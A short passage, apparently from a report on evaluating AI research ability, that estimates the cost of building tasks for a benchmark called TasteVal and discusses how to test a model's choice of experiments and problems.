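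Creating the projects would be harder. Jaffe and Sherburn spent an average of 30 hours designing and building each task, so 380 tasks at that rate would take more than five years of full-time work. Graded scores would reduce the number of tasks needed, since they contain more information than success or failure. Running the same few tasks many times would help much less, because most of the uncertainty in TasteVal comes from differences between tasks.

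This experiment would test how well a model chooses experiments and interprets results once it has a problem. To test how well it chooses problems, evaluators would have to ask each copy for several and pursue all of them, as Kanke did with small experiments. For problems that take a laboratory a year, even a small version of that test would be very expensive.
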